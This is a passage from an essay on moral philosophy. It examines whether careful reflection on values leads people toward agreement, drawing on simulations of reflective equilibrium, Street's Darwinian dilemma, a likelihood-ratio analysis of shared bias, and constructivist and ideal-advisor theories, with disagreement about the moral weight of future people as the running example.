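| First endpoint | P | a, b, c | d | e |
| Second endpoint | Q | c, d, e | b | a |

The computer breaks ties at random, and the result determines which endpoint a person reaches. Ruth could reach the first endpoint and Ivan the second, even if they started with the same judgements and standards and neither made a mistake by those standards. They would still share only one of their five original judgements, c.

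### Simulations from different starting points

Freivogel used this model to test whether reflective equilibrium brings people closer together. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and ran the procedure from two random starting points for each set. About half of these 26,000 runs could reach a full equilibrium, a state that has the highest possible score and whose principles imply exactly the judgements the person holds. In 77 per cent of those cases, the person could reach only one full equilibrium.

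Different starting points led to the same equilibrium much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria matched in 648 of those pairs, or 27 per cent.

Freivogel also used a looser test, which counts two positions as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. With his main weights, 7 per cent of pairs were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Many of the random starting positions contained hidden contradictions, which made them incompatible with every position. The procedure removes such contradictions, so part of the increase has little to do with people moving towards each other.

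He repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Systematicity | Account | Faithfulness | Pairs that reached the same endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

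Freivogel thinks that systematicity causes the agreement, because it leaves fewer principles worth considering. The top row supports him, but the bottom row is harder to interpret because it combines the lowest weight on systematicity with the highest weight on faithfulness. People who keep different starting judgements will agree less.

Some critics worry that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the procedure from all 2,186 possible starting positions. For a typical set, about 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions. But for every sentence in all 30 sets, some starting positions led to an equilibrium that included the sentence, and others led to one that included its denial.

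Freivogel was studying justification, but his results also show that reflection can make people agree more even when there are no moral facts to discover. The sentences in his simulations have no content. About a quarter of the pairs of simulated people still reached the same view, because they had the same arguments and the same preference for simple, far-reaching principles. This preference is an inductive bias, and making it strong enough increased agreement.

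Freivogel concludes that we should be pluralists about justification. On this view, Ruth and Ivan may both have justified views, each relative to their own starting judgements and standards. He adds that people who discover such a disagreement may have reason to revise further, which his model leaves out because its members never interact. But Ruth and Ivan already know they disagree, and each may have an explanation of why the other went wrong.

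### The realist case

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Many also treat moral intuitions as evidence. On this view, someone who considers a case of cruelty and finds that it strikes them as wrong has learned something, much as they would by looking at an object. If this is right, reflection on values is an open chain even without new facts about the world, because each new look at a case adds evidence. The endpoint could then be much closer to the truth than it would have been with the prior alone, as in the earlier chain where B was true.

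Moral history may support this view. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies have moved over the centuries towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individuals, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Slavery, for instance, was once accepted in many parts of the world, and almost no one defends it now.

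Huemer thinks the best explanation for societies' convergence on liberal values is that those values are correct and people have gradually come to see this. Societies with different religions and histories should have had different biases, which we wouldn't expect to push them all in the same direction, but the truth of liberal values could be a common cause.

Moral convergence could have other explanations, however. Growing wealth and trade may make people everywhere more tolerant of strangers. Excluded groups may gain enough power to demand equal treatment. Rich and powerful countries may spread their values, and others may copy them. When societies learn from each other, their agreement isn't independent evidence, and in Smith's simulated populations a grammar could take over just because it was more common at the start. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts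 that there seems to have been a global shift but argues that the historical record fits better with there being no independent moral truths.

A history of popular opinion is also only indirect evidence about careful reflection, because values can spread when the people who hold them have more influence, even if nobody changes their mind after thinking about the arguments. Huemer's explanation would gain support over its rivals if societies with little contact and different economic conditions moved towards the same values, and if there were evidence that arguments or intuitions caused the change. Such cases would be hard to find in a world with so much trade and migration.

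A realist has to say that at least one of Ruth and Ivan is wrong. Perhaps one has missed an argument or is more biased than the other. But if many pairs of equally careful people ended up disagreeing like this, we would have reason to doubt that reflection is a reliable guide to what we owe future people.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A bias that everyone shares could make people agree whether or not they were right. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution has given us many such biases. People who thought they had strong reasons to look after their children would have tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection could have made this judgement widespread.

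Street asks realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to independent truths about value. A realist can answer that they are unrelated, but then evolution shaped our judgements independently of the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those judgements were true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. Parents who feel bound to protect their children tend to have more surviving children, which explains why the feeling spread whether or not it is correct.

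In her view, reflection cannot remove evolution's influence, because we assess each moral judgement by relying on others that evolution also shaped. This strengthens Brandt's objection, because the problem could affect everyone's judgements in the same way, not just those of people with unusual starting judgements, such as the random killer.

Realists have defended both answers. Artiga (*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, 2015) argues that realists can resist the dilemma because the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. But even if those objections fail, we would still need positive evidence that our attitudes track moral facts.

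Other realists accept that evolution didn't select our moral beliefs for their truth but argue that it led us to some true ones anyway. Suppose that pain is usually bad for the person who feels it. Evolution made us dislike pain because it often accompanies injury, and that dislike leads us to judge that pain is bad, which would be true under this assumption. If pain isn't bad, our moral judgements are seriously mistaken, but that would be a problem for realists whether or not evolution shaped those judgements.

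This shows how a realist who already believes that pain is bad can explain being right about it. It gives no further evidence that pain is bad, because evolution would have led us to believe this whether or not it was true. It also helps less with questions such as how much weight people 500 years from now deserve, where we can't point to an equally obvious truth.

Evolution may well have favoured concern for people close to us over concern for distant strangers. If so, Ivan's discount fits an evolved bias better than Ruth's equal weights do. But Ruth's view might come from a different bias, such as a preference for simple principles, so this doesn't show that she is right.

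### How much agreement proves

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its new odds. If the claim and its denial were equally likely before the evidence and the ratio is 4, the claim is now four times as likely as its denial, so its probability is 80 per cent.

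Let M be the claim that future people count as much as present people, and assume, as moral realists do, that M is objectively true or false. Suppose someone who reflects carefully accepts M 70 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. One person's acceptance then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, in favour of M. If people's biases are independent, their ratios multiply, and ten people who all accept M give a ratio of nearly 4,800.

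Now suppose there is a probability b that everyone shares a bias strong enough to make them accept M whatever the truth. If they don't share it, they reflect independently, as before. The ratio for n people who all accept M is

```
[b + (1 − b) × 0.7^n] / [b + (1 − b) × 0.3^n]
```

| People who all accept M | No shared bias | 1% chance of a shared bias | 20% chance of a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
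| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 69 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 4,800 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

If M starts at even odds, agreement among ten independent people would raise its probability to 99.98 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a shared bias reduces this to 79 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance reduces it to 53 per cent.

In the last two columns, agreement among ten people is weaker evidence for M than agreement among five. Even if M were true, ten independent people with this level of reliability would all accept it only about 3 per cent of the time. When they do all accept it, a shared bias becomes a more plausible explanation.

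Agreement among more reliable people would be stronger evidence for M, but only up to a limit. If everyone would agree on M with probability b even if it were false, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/b. With a 20 per cent chance of such a shared bias, the ratio can't exceed 5, however many people agree. A thousand restarts of Nadia's reflection would have the same problem more severely, because her dispositions would affect every run.

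Street's argument can raise b by giving evolutionary reasons to expect a shared bias. It can also challenge the figures of 70 and 30 per cent, which the example assumed in the realist's favour. If people are equally likely to accept M whether it is true or false, the ratio is 1 however many of them agree.

This also explains why a realist might prefer Huemer's examples to agreement that parents should care for their children. An evolved bias towards one's own group can't easily explain a movement towards equal concern for strangers. Agreement that goes against a known bias is better evidence of moral truth than agreement that fits the bias, provided that wealth, power or imitation isn't producing it.

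Ruth's acceptance of M multiplies the odds by 7/3, and Ivan's rejection multiplies them by 3/7. The product is 1, so someone who trusted both equally would end with the same odds they started with.

### When the aim is to reveal a standpoint

Constructivists hold that truths about value depend on what follows from the standpoint of creatures who already value things, so a person's own standpoint helps to determine which values are correct for them. Street argues that antirealist views, which deny that there are independent truths about value, can accept that evolution shaped our judgements without making true judgements a coincidence. On these views, evolution helped to give us the values from which we reason, and there are no separate truths that it could have led us away from.

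For such a constructivist, Nadia learns what her own values commit her to if her reflection works properly. Her reflection doesn't fail just because its conclusion depends on her. Agreement with other people would mainly be evidence that their standpoints are similar to hers.

But where a chain ends can depend on Nadia without revealing her values. Her answers might drift because she places numbers too low on a line, or end at zero because she stops reconsidering there. A constructivist needs a way to distinguish her commitments from these accidents of procedure.

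A realist might welcome reflection removing the influence of bad initial judgements. But for a constructivist, Nadia's initial judgements are part of the standpoint from which she reasons, so a long process that erased them could replace her standpoint with another instead of showing what hers implies. The faithfulness term in Beisbart and colleagues' model guards against this to some extent.

A constructivist who ties values to each person's standpoint can say that Ruth and Ivan are both right, because each has reached the view that follows from their own values. But the random killer could then be right in the same sense, if killing fit with everything else that person valued. Other constructivists, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, try to avoid this by arguing that some moral commitments follow from the standpoint of any rational agent. If they are right that this holds for commitments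 about future people, Ruth or Ivan must have made a mistake.

### Competing idealisations

According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person depends on what a better-placed version of that person would want for them. The advisor might know all the facts, reason without error and have time to consider every argument. Fred's request for the wrong box is an easy case because he lacked only one fact.

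In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the related view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. Something like it had been his best guess about ethics, but he finds problems with it that he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Suppose instead that Ruth and Ivan are two ways Nadia could turn out. In one future, she reads arguments for impartiality before spending years raising children, and ends up with Ruth's view. In the other, she raises children first and ends up with Ivan's. Both versions have had the same experiences and heard the same arguments, but in a different order. If Nadia asks what her idealised self would value, there is no single answer. Beisbart and colleagues' tie between P and Q has the same structure, since one set of starting judgements leads to two equally good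 endpoints.

If two idealised versions of a person disagree about how much weight to give future people, she could accept only what both agree on. That would settle some questions, but not this one. She could also choose the better idealisation, but she would need a standard for choosing. If she relies on her present values, she is no longer treating her idealised values as the final authority. If she asks an idealised self to choose, she first has to decide which one to ask.

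These difficulties would matter less if every reasonable way of idealising Nadia led to the same values. Whether they would is an empirical question about how she would develop. Carlsmith thinks that without strong empirical assumptions of this kind, idealised values can't provide the privileged standard that some people hope for. He still allows that people can be wrong about how to get what they value, and can choose how much authority to give a hypothetical version of themselves.

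He worries that someone could passively treat their future values as facts to discover, when part of the task is to decide what kind of person to become. If Nadia learned that ten more years of reflection would make her like Ivan, she could take this as advice or as a warning to avoid that reflection.
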